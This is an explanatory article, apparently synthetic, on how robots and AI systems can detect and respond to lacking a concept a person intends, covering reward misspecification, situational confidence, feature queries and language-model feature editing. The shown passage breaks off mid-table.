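# What an AI should do when it lacks the concept a person intends

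## What it means to lack the concept a person intends

A robot arm is carrying a full cup of coffee across a table, and an open laptop is in the way. The owner wants the cup to stay clear of the laptop, but the robot compares possible movements only by how far its hand travels and how much the cup tilts. A separate collision avoidance system keeps it from bumping into the laptop, but nothing else in its software has to do with laptops. The robot carries the coffee over the keyboard because that is the shortest level path.

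The same problem can arise in any machine that learns its goals from people. A person's intent may depend on a distinction that the machine can't express, and then the machine will misinterpret even careful instructions and patient demonstrations. Roboticists have studied this most directly, while decision theorists and researchers on concept learning and language models have studied related problems. What the machine should do once it detects that something is missing depends a good deal on the kind of gap, because several quite different gaps can lead to the same mistake.

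### Features, weights and the goals a robot can consider

A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation that a system can use to judge outcomes. For example, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) defines a laptop feature for a robot arm carrying a cup. Its value is zero when the hand is more than 0.3 metres from the laptop horizontally, and highest when the hand is directly above it. The hand's height doesn't affect the value, because the aim is to keep the cup from passing over the laptop.

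A reward function combines features into a score for behaviour, with higher scores for behaviour closer to what the person wants. Roboticists often use a cost function, which is the same thing with the sign reversed, and usually make it a weighted sum. For the robot above:

cost of a path = w₁ × length + w₂ × tilt

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each feature counts. Each pair of weights is one hypothesis about what the owner wants, and together the pairs form the robot's hypothesis space, the full set of goals it can consider. For this robot, learning means finding the right pair.

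To learn from people, the robot needs some assumption about how their behaviour relates to their wishes. People don't move perfectly, so the assumption must allow for error. Under the usual choice, the noisily rational model, a person picks each path with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost). Low-cost paths are likely, high-cost paths are unlikely but possible, and β controls how steeply the probability falls as cost rises. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) explains that a person acts at random when β = 0 and always chooses the best option when β = ∞. When the robot sees a demonstration, meaning an example of the whole task done as the person wants it, it uses Bayes' rule to shift its belief towards the weights that would have made that demonstration likely.

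### Three paths past a laptop

Suppose the owner's true objective is to minimize the path's length plus a penalty of 2 if the path goes over the laptop. Tilt is equal on every path, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

| Path | Length | Over the laptop? | Owner's true cost | Robot's cost, without tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.0 | yes | 3.0 | 1.0 × w₁ |
| Around the laptop | 1.3 | no | 1.3 | 1.3 × w₁ |
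| Curved, but still over it | 1.3 | yes | 3.3 | 1.3 × w₁ |

The owner prefers the detour to the straight path, with penalties of 1.3 and 3.0. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, she chooses the detour about 85% of the time when those are the only two options. But the robot calculates a higher penalty for the detour, by 0.3 × w₁, for every positive w₁. Changing w₂ doesn't affect this difference, because tilt adds the same amount to both paths. So no positive weights on length and tilt make the robot prefer the detour.

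The problem gets worse when the robot learns from the owner's demonstrations. With w₁ = 1, the robot's model gives her detour a probability of 43% if β = 1 and 5% if β = 10, so the more competent the robot assumes she is, the less likely her choice seems. Estimating β from such unlikely choices is one way to detect the missing concept. If the robot instead keeps β fixed as it learns, it can make her detours more probable only by lowering w₁. After a hundred detours, it will be very sure of the false conclusion that she doesn't mind long paths.

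A negative weight on length would make the robot take the detour here, but it would also make the robot go the long way round everywhere. No other formula built from length and tilt would capture the owner's intent either. The third path in the table has the same length and tilt as the detour, so any such formula, whatever its signs and however complicated, must score the two paths equally. The owner scores them 2 points apart. The robot lacks the concept she intends because her intent depends on a distinction that its hypothesis space cannot express. When no hypothesis available to the robot is correct, the problem is called misspecification.

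*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a review of over 100 robotics papers, says that a person's true objective should be realizable in the robot's representation, meaning that the robot's features suffice to express it. But it also says that listing in advance everything that might matter to somebody is unrealistic. Raw camera images do, in a sense, contain the laptop, but learning a robust reward function directly from images takes a huge amount of varied data, which is a lot to ask of one person. Language models have made it much easier to add features, since they can write code for a new one in response to a spoken complaint, but somebody still has to make that complaint.

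### Conditions that resemble a missing concept

Ordinary uncertainty is easy to mistake for a missing concept. Suppose the robot has a laptop feature that equals 1 for paths over the laptop, with an unknown weight w. The straight path now has a cost of 1.0 + w and the detour has a cost of 1.3, so the detour is better whenever w exceeds 0.3. One demonstration shifts the robot's belief towards such weights, and a few more largely settle the question. The robot already had the concept and only had to learn its weight. Bobu and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that methods that keep a full probability distribution over possible goals estimate which hypothesis is correct, but not whether any of them is. A robot can be very unsure how much length and tilt matter and still give no probability to its owner caring about laptops.

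Ambiguity is a separate case, because the system can represent several readings that all fit what the person said. If there are two laptops on the table and the owner says "mind the laptop", a robot that can represent both just doesn't know which one the owner means. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that language models often recognise this sort of ambiguity but mostly answer anyway.

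Whether a request is ambiguous to a system also depends on what information the system has. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. They define world ambiguity as the number of correct answers a question admits, which is two here regardless of who is answering. Model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model can produce with more than negligible probability. A model that has information about only the 2016 film has a model ambiguity of one, so it cannot offer the user a choice between readings. On a standard set of ambiguous questions, larger models could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of producing them all.

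So a gap in knowledge can make an ambiguous question look unambiguous. But a model can sometimes recognize the ambiguity in a way that the count of answers does not capture. A model that has never heard of the 1967 film may still know that popular books get filmed more than once, and it can ask "which version?" without being able to name the alternatives. To do that, it needs the general idea of a version. The robot with only length and tilt has no comparable general idea.

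Sometimes the feature is on the list and the person just taught it badly. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a user who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee and keeps the mug away from the laptop, but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) detects such neglect by computing how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next, on the assumption that people hold steady what they attend to. Irrelevant features vary too, such as the distance to an apple on the same table, so the method has to filter those out before it asks the user anything. Merker and colleagues then have the robot keep its beliefs about the laptop, start afresh on distance to the person, assume that the apple doesn't matter, and show the user pairs of movements to choose between. In simulation, this beat a standard way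 of choosing such questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. But all of this relies on a given set of candidate features, because a robot cannot compute the variance of a feature it doesn't have.

A feature can also be too narrow or too broad. Someone who says "don't spill coffee on my laptop" probably cares about electronics in general. A robot that learns to avoid only the laptop will fail when there is a phone on the table, and one that learns to avoid all objects will take needless detours around a wooden bowl. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from leaving out relevant features or tracking irrelevant ones. The categories overlap somewhat, since the robot does lack a distinction it needs once the phone arrives, but the remedies differ. In the paper's simulated navigation tests, a method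 that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when a feature was absent, but 0.59 when the existing feature was too narrow.

Language models can often infer a person's intent at the right level of abstraction, but not reliably. *GIFT* (2026) uses a language model to infer the intent behind demonstrations. It did better than surface similarity on more than 50 unfamiliar objects, but its stated limitations include unpredictable changes in the level of abstraction.

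Finally, two parties may use one word for different things. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026) imagine a client who asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The client means bold shapes and very little text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. Both readings are sensible. The two sides share background in the usual sense, since they agree on which poster it is, who will look at it and what the request was, but they differ over what "appealing" involves.

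They call this conceptual misalignment, which they define as a divergence between two "situated conceptual frames". A frame is a person's or system's working interpretation of a concept for the task at hand. It contains the attributes that seem relevant, the values those should take, how they depend on each other, the constraints on them, the direction of improvement, their relative importance, and a broader framing (a children's museum display, say, or a birthday invitation). The breakdown is useful because the complaint "too childish" could come from any of these parts. If both frames include colour but specify different colours, the system has the concept and has set it wrongly. If the system's frame leaves out the amount of text, it lacks something that the client's depends on, which is much closer to the coffee case. Subramonyam and colleagues developed the framework through reading,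 discussion and worked examples, so it provides a vocabulary but doesn't estimate how common each kind of divergence is. They also do not claim that a frame describes what goes on inside a model.

The two senses of a word can be very different. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers taught the language model Gemma new words for particular kinds of answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" then produced a short one, as did the same request to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, though English speakers don't use "lack" to mean "short". The laptop feature in robotics is a subtler example. The 2020 work on misspecification penalised closeness to the laptop within a sphere, whereas the 2022 version measures only horizontal distance. Both features are called "laptop", but a cup held high above the keyboard can be outside the sphere and still be in the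 worst possible place by the second measure.

### What a language model can lack

The robot has a list of features, and anyone who reads it can see that the laptop is not on it. A language model has no such list, and "it lacks the concept" can mean at least three things.

A model that lacks the concept a person intends may never have learned it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines each have some concepts the other lacks. They expect that even apparently shared concepts, such as the sentiment of a text, would differ on close inspection. They offer this view as a starting point for research and don't measure the differences.

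Or the model may have learned the concept but fail to use it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished this failure from never having learned something, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could produce it when given the original passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Across the models tested, reasoning enabled models to recall 40–65% of the stored facts they could not produce directly.

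Those are facts, whereas a concept is a rule that one can apply to new cases, according to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). The seven models it tested, all now badly out of date, correctly defined concepts such as the haiku 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It identified what a character in a story knew or believed 99.4% of the time but predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the figure to 63.2%. A reminder would not help a model that lacked the idea entirely,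 so some of the ability was probably there already, although Saxena and colleagues warn that such a recovery does not prove the model had stored everything it needed.

Third, the model may have the concept but lack facts about the user. In a test from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a simulated patient told GPT-6 Sol, "I'd like to focus on what I should do next." The model gave next steps without asking about earlier vision correction or changes in near vision. This omission is no reason to think the model doesn't know what glasses are.

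Litvak and Liu (2026) argue in *The Severance Problem* that there is a deeper version of this. If someone asks whether to take a job offer and the model doesn't know that the person's partner has just lost a job, that is first-order unawareness. In second-order unawareness, the model doesn't register that there is a family situation to know about, so it never asks. Litvak and Liu gave five models 30 requests for advice and counted how many relevant unknowns each answer raised. Adding stored facts about the user lowered the count for every model, for example from 2.55 to 2.18 for Claude Sonnet 4. Part of that drop is expected, since a model with more facts has fewer unknowns left to raise. But many remained, because the counts rose to between 2.9 and 4.2 when the same models got the same facts with a list of six kinds of personal circumstance, such as health, deadlines and dependents, with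 the gaps marked as unknown. The models already knew what health and dependents are, which suggests that their second-order unawareness is mostly a failure to apply categories they already have, and is much easier to fix than the robot's trouble with the laptop.

A system that notices a gap can respond in four broad ways. It can ask the person what matters in the situation, to find out which feature is missing. It can ask the person to show it, either by demonstrating the whole task or by giving a feature trace, a guided movement from where the feature is strong (the hand directly above the laptop) to where it is weak. It can stop, abstain or leave the choice to the person. Or it can finish the task cautiously, limiting both what it learns from input it cannot explain and the harm that could follow. Bobu and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a robot working close to someone might discard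 a correction it cannot explain and carry on as planned. In the coffee example, it would move the coffee over the laptop again.

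## How a system can tell that a concept is missing

Before a robot can ask, stop or carry on carefully, it has to detect that a concept is missing. It can't do this by checking its list of features, because the missing one isn't on it, so the evidence has to come from what people do. If the owner pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, a robot that measures only path length and tilt detects only that the path got longer. One odd push could be a slip, but Bobu and colleagues argued in 2020 that if a person's input looks irrational under every goal the robot can consider, the robot's set of goals is probably wrong. Bobu presents this as the method's central insight in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*.

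This approach assumes that a gap in the robot's list of features is more likely than senseless behavior by a person. That assumption seems reasonable for a household robot, though people sometimes behave in ways that make it false.

### Estimating the goal and the confidence together

The parameter β sets how closely a person's choices follow the cost function, and most methods fix it in advance. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate β along with the weights. They called the estimate situational confidence and treated it as a measure of how well the robot's available goals explain the person's input.

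Write θ for a full set of weights and u for the person's input, such as a demonstration or a push. After each input, the robot updates a joint belief over θ and β by Bayes' rule:

new belief in (θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) × old belief in (θ, β)

The noisily rational model gives P(u | θ, β), the probability of the person's input u. A high β puts nearly all the probability on the inputs that are near-optimal under θ, so it predicts well if the person picks one of them and very badly otherwise. A low β spreads the probability out, so its prediction is never very wrong. The system's belief therefore moves towards a θ with a high β if the input is near-optimal under that θ, and towards low values of β for every θ if the input is far from optimal under all of them.

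The laptop example shows this with small numbers. To keep the arithmetic short, take one robot that measures only length and another that measures length and whether the path crosses the laptop, with the right weights for both. The owner chooses the detour (length 1.3) over the straight path (length 1.0). The two robots' models give her choice these probabilities:

| β | Length only | Length and laptop |
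|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 52% |
| 1 | 43% | 68% |
| 10 | 5% | 99.9% |

Suppose both robots start by giving the three values of β equal probability, and the owner takes the detour five times. The robot with the laptop feature ends up giving β = 10 a probability of 84%. The robot without it gives 67% to β = 0.1 and practically nothing to β = 10. Its best explanation is that the owner chooses almost at random, which is the warning sign that it lacks a concept.

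Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so β can be interpreted only once the overall size of the weights is fixed. Bobu and colleagues fix it by requiring the squares of the weights to add up to 1. (The second robot above therefore uses weights of about 0.45 and 0.89, which keeps the owner's ratio of 1 to 2.) Their robot compared 19 sets of weights on three features at nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, using a sample of 1,500 paths to stand in for all the movements a person might have made. The robot can report that a concept may be missing when the most likely β is below some threshold for every set of weights. Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations, because only the relative size of β is informative.

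A robot that tracks only which goal is most likely will miss all this. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, studied a simulated arm that helps a person steer it by keyboard. The robot knew of a green goal and a purple goal, but the person was heading for a red one. The usual calculation divides each known goal's probability by the total for all known goals, so the results add up to 1. If the movement has a one-in-a-million chance under the green goal and a one-in-a-billion chance under the purple one, the robot becomes 99.9% sure of green, even though green explains the movement very poorly. In the test, the robot's belief in one of the known goals quickly went to 1, while its estimate of β stayed low for both.

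### Confidence from a single push

Updating the joint belief takes too long while someone is pushing on a moving arm, so Bobu and colleagues used a shortcut for physical corrections. They assumed that a person decides how she wants the features to change, then tries to get that change with little effort. The robot measures the push and its effect on the features it knows, and calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect. If the person pushed much harder than that, the extra effort probably went into changing something the robot doesn't measure.

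The estimate of β, written β̂, is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

- u is the push the person applied, and ‖u‖² is its squared size.
- u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features in the same way.
- k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push.
- λ is the weight the model puts on the person's effort.

The formula is a maximum-likelihood estimate. Under the shortcut, the probability of the push is proportional to β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)). As β increases, the first factor grows and the second shrinks, faster when the person has wasted more effort. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives k/(2β) = λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²), which rearranges to the estimate above.

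Suppose k = 2, λ = 1 and the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table. The owner pushes almost straight down with ‖u‖² = 5, and the most efficient push with the same effect on height has ‖u*‖² = 4.9. Then β̂ = 2 / (2 × 0.1) = 10. If she instead pushes one unit down and two units sideways, ‖u‖² is still 1 + 4 = 5, but the downward part alone would have lowered the cup just as much, so ‖u*‖² = 1 and β̂ = 2 / (2 × 4) = 0.25. The confidence is forty times lower for the second push, although she pushed equally hard both times.

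Whether 0.25 is low enough to worry about depends on the setting, because a different λ would rescale every estimate. Bobu and colleagues therefore collected corrections where they knew what the person was trying to change. They fitted one distribution to the β̂ values of explainable corrections and another to the rest. The robot compares each new β̂ with both distributions to get the probability that its features explain the correction. It does this separately for each feature, because people often shift several by accident. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* uses a simple threshold instead. When β̂ falls below it, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature, then learns from the original correction.

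### Tests with people

To test the method on demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it held a cup of coffee. They moved the arm from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were efficiency of movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers analysed the recordings afterwards, so the robot didn't learn or react during the demonstrations.

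When the instruction was to keep the coffee away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations made the robot highly confident in the correct weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. Pooling all 12 made the robot more certain of the correct weights, but the most likely β was only about 1, compared with 100 for one good demonstration alone. The lower β seems right, since the demonstrations as a group were less consistent than the best one.

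The researchers also asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that none of the three features measures. This time the robot's belief was spread over all the sets of weights and sat at low values of β. Combining the 12 demonstrations moved even more of the belief to the lowest values.

For corrections, they recruited 12 more people. The robot followed a fixed path, and each person pushed it once during a run to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. The researchers then recalculated β̂ with different features on the robot's list, so the same push could be explainable in one analysis and unexplainable in another. β̂ was significantly higher for explainable corrections (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017).

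This is good evidence of a difference on average, but it doesn't show how often the robot would misjudge a single push. Estimates for unexplainable pushes were close to zero, while those for explainable pushes were higher on average and varied widely, because some people correct a robot more efficiently than others. The test's many data points also came from only 12 people. Still, the difference was big enough to be useful. In a later user study, a robot that learned less from pushes it couldn't explain picked up fewer wrong lessons.

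### When a known feature hides a missing one

The same experiments include a case where the method fails. The researchers again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. From there, some paths that avoided the person also happened to stay well clear of the laptop. For one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared only about the laptop. Its confidence did not show that it lacked a feature for distance to a person.

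Other people in the same group took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop. Their demonstrations correctly gave low confidence. With all 12 combined, confidence stayed fairly low, although the laptop explanation was slightly ahead of the others. The variety in how people moved kept the robot from becoming confident in the wrong explanation. If everyone had swung wide of the laptop, more demonstrations would only have increased its confidence in that explanation.

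This failure is worse than it looks because the robot may behave well for a long time. As long as the laptop stays where it is, avoiding it also keeps the coffee away from the person. When somebody puts the laptop away, the robot loses its only reason to keep the cup away from the person, and nobody could have predicted this from its earlier estimates.

### When clumsy input makes a known feature look missing

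A robot can also treat a concept as missing when it already has it. The researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which was one of the robot's three features. The robot computed this feature by adding up the distance to the table at every point along the path. The best path by that measure lowers the cup immediately and then moves it along just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so they did the task badly by the robot's formula, and a single demonstration gave several modest peaks of belief instead of one clear one. If the robot had flagged such a demonstration, it would have been asking about a feature it already had. Given all 12 demonstrations together, the robot did settle on closeness to the table, with a reasonably high β.

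Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the feature being hard to demonstrate. But most of us would lower a full cup gradually, so the robot's formula for "close to the table" may have been a poor match for what people mean by it. The value of β can't show which explanation is right. A low value may mean that a feature is missing, or that the person doesn't choose in the way the noisily rational model assumes, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the two.

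*Robots That Know What to Ask* makes the problem more precise by giving each feature its own β, which represents how much care the person took over that feature while demonstrating. In the model, a feature affects behaviour only through the product of its weight and its β. If the product is zero, the person may not care about the feature, or she may care a lot but have been too busy keeping the cup upright. The model predicts the same demonstrations in both cases, so collecting more under the same conditions won't distinguish them. The robot has to direct the person's attention to the feature and see whether her behaviour changes.

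### Why more expressive models miss more gaps

Giving the robot a richer hypothesis space reduces the number of things it can't represent. But it also makes the remaining gaps harder to detect, because a larger space is more likely to contain a wrong hypothesis that fits.

If the robot that measures only length can consider negative weights as well as positive ones, it can explain the owner's detour by assuming that she likes long paths. With β = 10, this hypothesis gives her choice a probability of 95%, whereas without negative weights the robot could give it at most 50%. The robot still knows nothing about laptops, but its confidence is now high, so it has no reason to signal that a concept is missing.

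The next day, the laptop is gone and the owner takes the straight path. At β = 10, someone who likes long paths would do that only 5% of the time. The probability of both days' choices together is then about 4.5%, whether the weight is positive or negative, while choosing at random would produce them 25% of the time. The robot's best estimate of β therefore drops to zero. Contradictory advice can expose a missing feature in much the same way.

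The empty table exposed the wrong conclusion, which any number of further detours around the laptop would have strengthened. In an expressive hypothesis space, almost any single input will fit some hypothesis reasonably well, so the robot will mistake a missing concept for slight noise. To find the gap, it needs enough varied input that no single wrong hypothesis can fit everything. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental difficulty and probably the biggest limitation of their method.

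A system that learns its reward function directly from camera images is an extreme case, because it could attribute one detour to the laptop, the colour of the tablecloth or the side of the table nearest the window. Bobu and colleagues tested situational confidence only on simple movement tasks with a few features, where it should work best, and didn't measure how detection gets worse as the hypothesis space grows.

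### Looking at variation and language instead

Two methods from 2026 use other kinds of evidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* looks for known features that vary a lot between demonstrations. What counts as a lot depends on the feature, so the researchers simulated demonstrators who cared about each feature and others who ignored it. They recorded how much the feature varied in each case. The robot compares the variation in a real person's demonstrations with these two references and picks the set of neglected features that best fits the overall pattern.

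Before this, the language model GPT-5.2 removes features irrelevant to the task. It is prompted to keep a feature only if ignoring that feature would commonly lead to a clearly bad result, and to drop the feature if in doubt. As a result, someone with an unusual concern may never be asked about it.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* has a language model judge directly whether the feature list is sufficient. When a user types a complaint, GPT-4o receives it along with the task, a scene description, earlier corrections and the current feature list, and must either propose one new feature or reply that none is needed. The approach builds on *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), which alternated between having a language model suggest features that would explain a person's demonstrations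 and using standard methods to learn the features' weights.

The model's big advantage over β is that it can identify the missing concept. A sideways push produces the same low β̂ whether the person is worried about a laptop, a sleeping cat or a wet patch on the table. If the person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model has much less to infer.

When the researchers tested the step that adds features on its own, it made 9 errors in 105 trials, or 8.6%. The trials covered seven scenarios in a small grid world, four that called for a new feature and three that didn't. The error figure combines unnecessary additions, omissions and wrong features, so we can't tell from it whether the model more often added features it didn't need or missed ones it did. The trials used GPT-4o, which is an old model by now, and a current one might well do better. The method also relies on common sense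 about what people usually want, so it fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

A more basic limitation is that the user has to complain about the right thing. One of the paper's test sequences begins with a user who sees only a bowl, mistakenly believes that it matters and types "Go near the bowl". The robot then adds a bowl feature. Real people make similar mistakes. In the user study for *Robots That Know What to Ask*, participants who watched the robot perform its planned movement often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn, even though the researchers had told them all four objectives beforehand.

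| Method | Evidence it uses | Can it detect a feature that isn't on the list? | Does it identify the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational confidence | Input that looks inefficient under every known goal | Yes | No |
| Variation between demonstrations | Known features that the person didn't hold steady | No | Yes |
| Language model check | A complaint in words | Yes, if the complaint points to it | Yes |

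Situational confidence and the language model check complement each other. A low β̂ could prompt the robot to ask what is wrong, and a language model could turn the answer into a feature. None of these papers tests that combination, but it seems like an obvious thing to try.

### What misses and false alarms cost

If a robot doesn't detect that it lacks a concept, it keeps helping with the wrong goal. Zurek and colleagues compared their method with an older one that takes more control as the arm gets closer to the goal it has predicted. When the person steered towards the red goal, which the robot didn't know, the path passed near the green one. The older system then moved the arm towards green, and the person had to work against it to go anywhere else. Because such a robot never registers the task as new, the task stays just as hard for the user however many times they repeat it.

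Failing to detect a missing concept also damages what the robot has already learned. In the 2020 corrections data, pushes meant for a feature the robot lacked still noticeably changed the features it had. A robot that assumes every push is about the features it knows will adjust their weights, and its owner may then have to correct behavior that was fine before she pushed it.

False alarms waste people's time and can also make the robot perform worse. In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot relearns from scratch any feature it flags as badly taught, which is sensible if the diagnosis is right. In their simulated coffee task, the robot sometimes flagged height above the table even though the demonstrations had taught that feature well. It then made worse choices than it needed to until the user's answers had replaced the lost information.

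With language corrections, irrelevant features cause the damage. In one group of grid-world tests, the robot needed to add one feature and drop an irrelevant one. The method that could only add features scored 0.59 out of 1, while the full method scored 1.00. Over longer sequences of corrections, the simpler methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

Raising the threshold on β̂ catches more gaps but produces more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An unnecessary question about a laptop takes a few seconds to answer, while coffee spilled on the keyboard may ruin the laptop. But an owner who keeps being asked about things she has already taught the robot will probably switch it off or stop reading its questions. There is little evidence on how soon that happens. In both user studies by Merker, Walker and Bobu, the researchers gave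 the robot the correct diagnosis, so no participant faced a false alarm.

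## The case for asking which feature is missing

When the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop and the robot can't explain the push, its simplest option is to ask her what it is overlooking. The argument for asking is that examples of the task teach features only indirectly, since a single detour around the laptop has many possible explanations. According to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the difficulty is that a demonstration has to convey both which features matter and how much each one counts.

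### Three kinds of question

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguished three kinds of question a robot can ask its teacher. In a label query, the robot performs the task and asks whether it did it correctly. In a demonstration query, it sets up a situation, for example by moving its hand to an unusual starting position, and asks the person to show it what to do from there. In a feature query, it asks about one aspect of the task in general, such as whether the angle of the bottle matters.

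In an experiment to see which of these types of question people ask, 12 participants learned four tasks from videos and asked an experimenter questions. The tasks were abstract versions of everyday ones, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Making a sandwich, for example, became stacking coloured circles. Each participant asked roughly 41 questions, of which 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries.

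The set-up probably contributed to that majority. Participants had to ask at least three questions per task. They could also replay each task's two videos at any time, so they had less reason to request another demonstration. The feature category was also broad, since it included any general question about an aspect of the task.

In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two scripted questions. Thirteen participants (72%) ranked the feature queries as the smartest, and 11 ranked the demonstration queries as the least smart. Ease of answering came out differently:

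| Query type | Skill | People who ranked it easiest | Average time to ask | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Cereal | 10 | 14.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Demonstration | Salad | 3 | 7.4 s | 24.1 s |
| Feature | Soft drink | 5 | 9.6 s | 7.2 s |

The differences in ease weren't statistically significant. Several people had trouble understanding the feature queries, and the experimenter had to repeat them. Excluding those cases, answers took 4.1 seconds on average. People can answer label queries quickly, but asking one is slow because the robot has to perform the whole movement first.

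None of this shows that a robot learns more from feature queries. Cakmak and Thomaz didn't run a learning algorithm on the answers, and they always paired each type of question with the same skill. Calling a question "smartest" is also only an opinion. They warn that feature queries are the hardest for a robot to generate in a form people can understand. Simon partly overcame this difficulty by acting out its questions, holding the bottle at different heights as it asked whether it could pour from there.

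A bigger difficulty for a robot that lacks a concept is that the feature queries in the first experiment all require the asker to have the feature in mind already. They took four forms: does this feature matter, must it have this value, may it have this value, and what values may it have? A robot that measures only length and tilt could ask all four about both without ever asking about the laptop. But one participant, learning to put blue objects in a bin, asked the sort of question the robot needs: "Is color the only criterion or are there other requirements?" The robot could ask that without any idea what the other requirements might be.

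Open questions also let a teacher mention conditions that a yes or no leaves out. Most of the participants' questions (81%) called for a yes or a no, and Cakmak and Thomaz recommend closed questions because people find them easy to answer. But one of Simon's teachers answered yes to a question about pouring cereal, then wrote in the questionnaire that this would work only with a full box. Simon heard only the "yes", and how full the box is could well be a feature that it lacked.

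### Asking for the reason behind a choice

A robot can also add a feature query to a question it was going to ask anyway. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, worked on cars that learn how their passengers like to be driven. The usual method is to show someone two drives and ask which is better. The researchers also asked which feature was most responsible for the choice.

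A small example shows what this adds. Suppose drive A keeps further from other cars than drive B and is also faster, and that each of these features differs by 1. One passenger gives distance a weight of 3 and speed a weight of 1, while another has these the other way round. Both prefer A, by the same total of 4, so their choice tells the car nothing about which kind of passenger it has. For the second question, Basu and colleagues assume that

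P(person names feature f) ∝ exp(β × weight of f × size of the difference in f)

With β = 1, the first passenger names distance 88% of the time and the second 12%. One answer therefore shifts the odds between the two by a factor of more than 7.

In simulations with 20 different sets of true preferences, the car learned faster with the extra question, even when the simulated people made mistakes. Ten students then answered 20 questions of each type and compared the results in ten new situations. They chose the drive learned with feature queries 74% of the time. People also seemed to compare drives more accurately when they had to give a reason. In a pilot study, the estimated β for their comparisons was 5.65, compared with 1.6 without the feature question. This may be partly because the algorithm picked easier pairs, favouring drives that differed in only a few features.

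Letting people say "I don't know" to the feature question also helped. In one simulated case, it raised the probability that the car gave to the true weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. When the car also tried to predict who would say "I don't know" and chose its questions accordingly, that probability fell to 0.003, which surprised Basu and colleagues.

All these answers come from a list of seven features that the car already has, such as speed and distance to the edge of the road. A passenger who prefers drive A because it brakes more gently won't find that on the list. She can name the closest feature or say "I don't know", but neither answer shows that the list is incomplete. A "something else" option would be easy to add and would give the car a good reason to ask an open question.

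### Asking for the name of something unknown

The agents in Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, do ask about things missing from their list. In the main example, an agent decides how to grow barley, and an expert occasionally tells it that a different action would have been better. Suppose the agent observes only soil type and rainfall. After one harvest, the expert says it should have used fertiliser. After another with the same soil and rainfall, the expert says it should not have. The agent assumes that the expert is always right, so the two situations must have differed in some way it doesn't observe. It asks what was different, and the expert might answer that the temperature was high, even if the agent didn't know about temperature before.

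The agent asks a similar question when rewards are unexpected. In the barley example, if two harvests have different rewards but are the same in every respect the agent thinks matters, it asks what else it should care about besides yield and protein. One possible answer is bad publicity. The agent could guess instead, but it would then have to be ready to retract each guess, which would greatly complicate its reasoning.

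Innes and colleagues tested this on ten randomly generated problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables, of which the agent initially knew two. They measured how much reward its choices lost on average compared with the best possible ones, on a scale where rewards ran from 0 to 50. These are the losses after 3,000 pieces of evidence:

| Agent | Problem where the asking agent did best | Problem where it did worst |
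|---|---|---|
| Never adds a variable | 1.85 | 3.05 |
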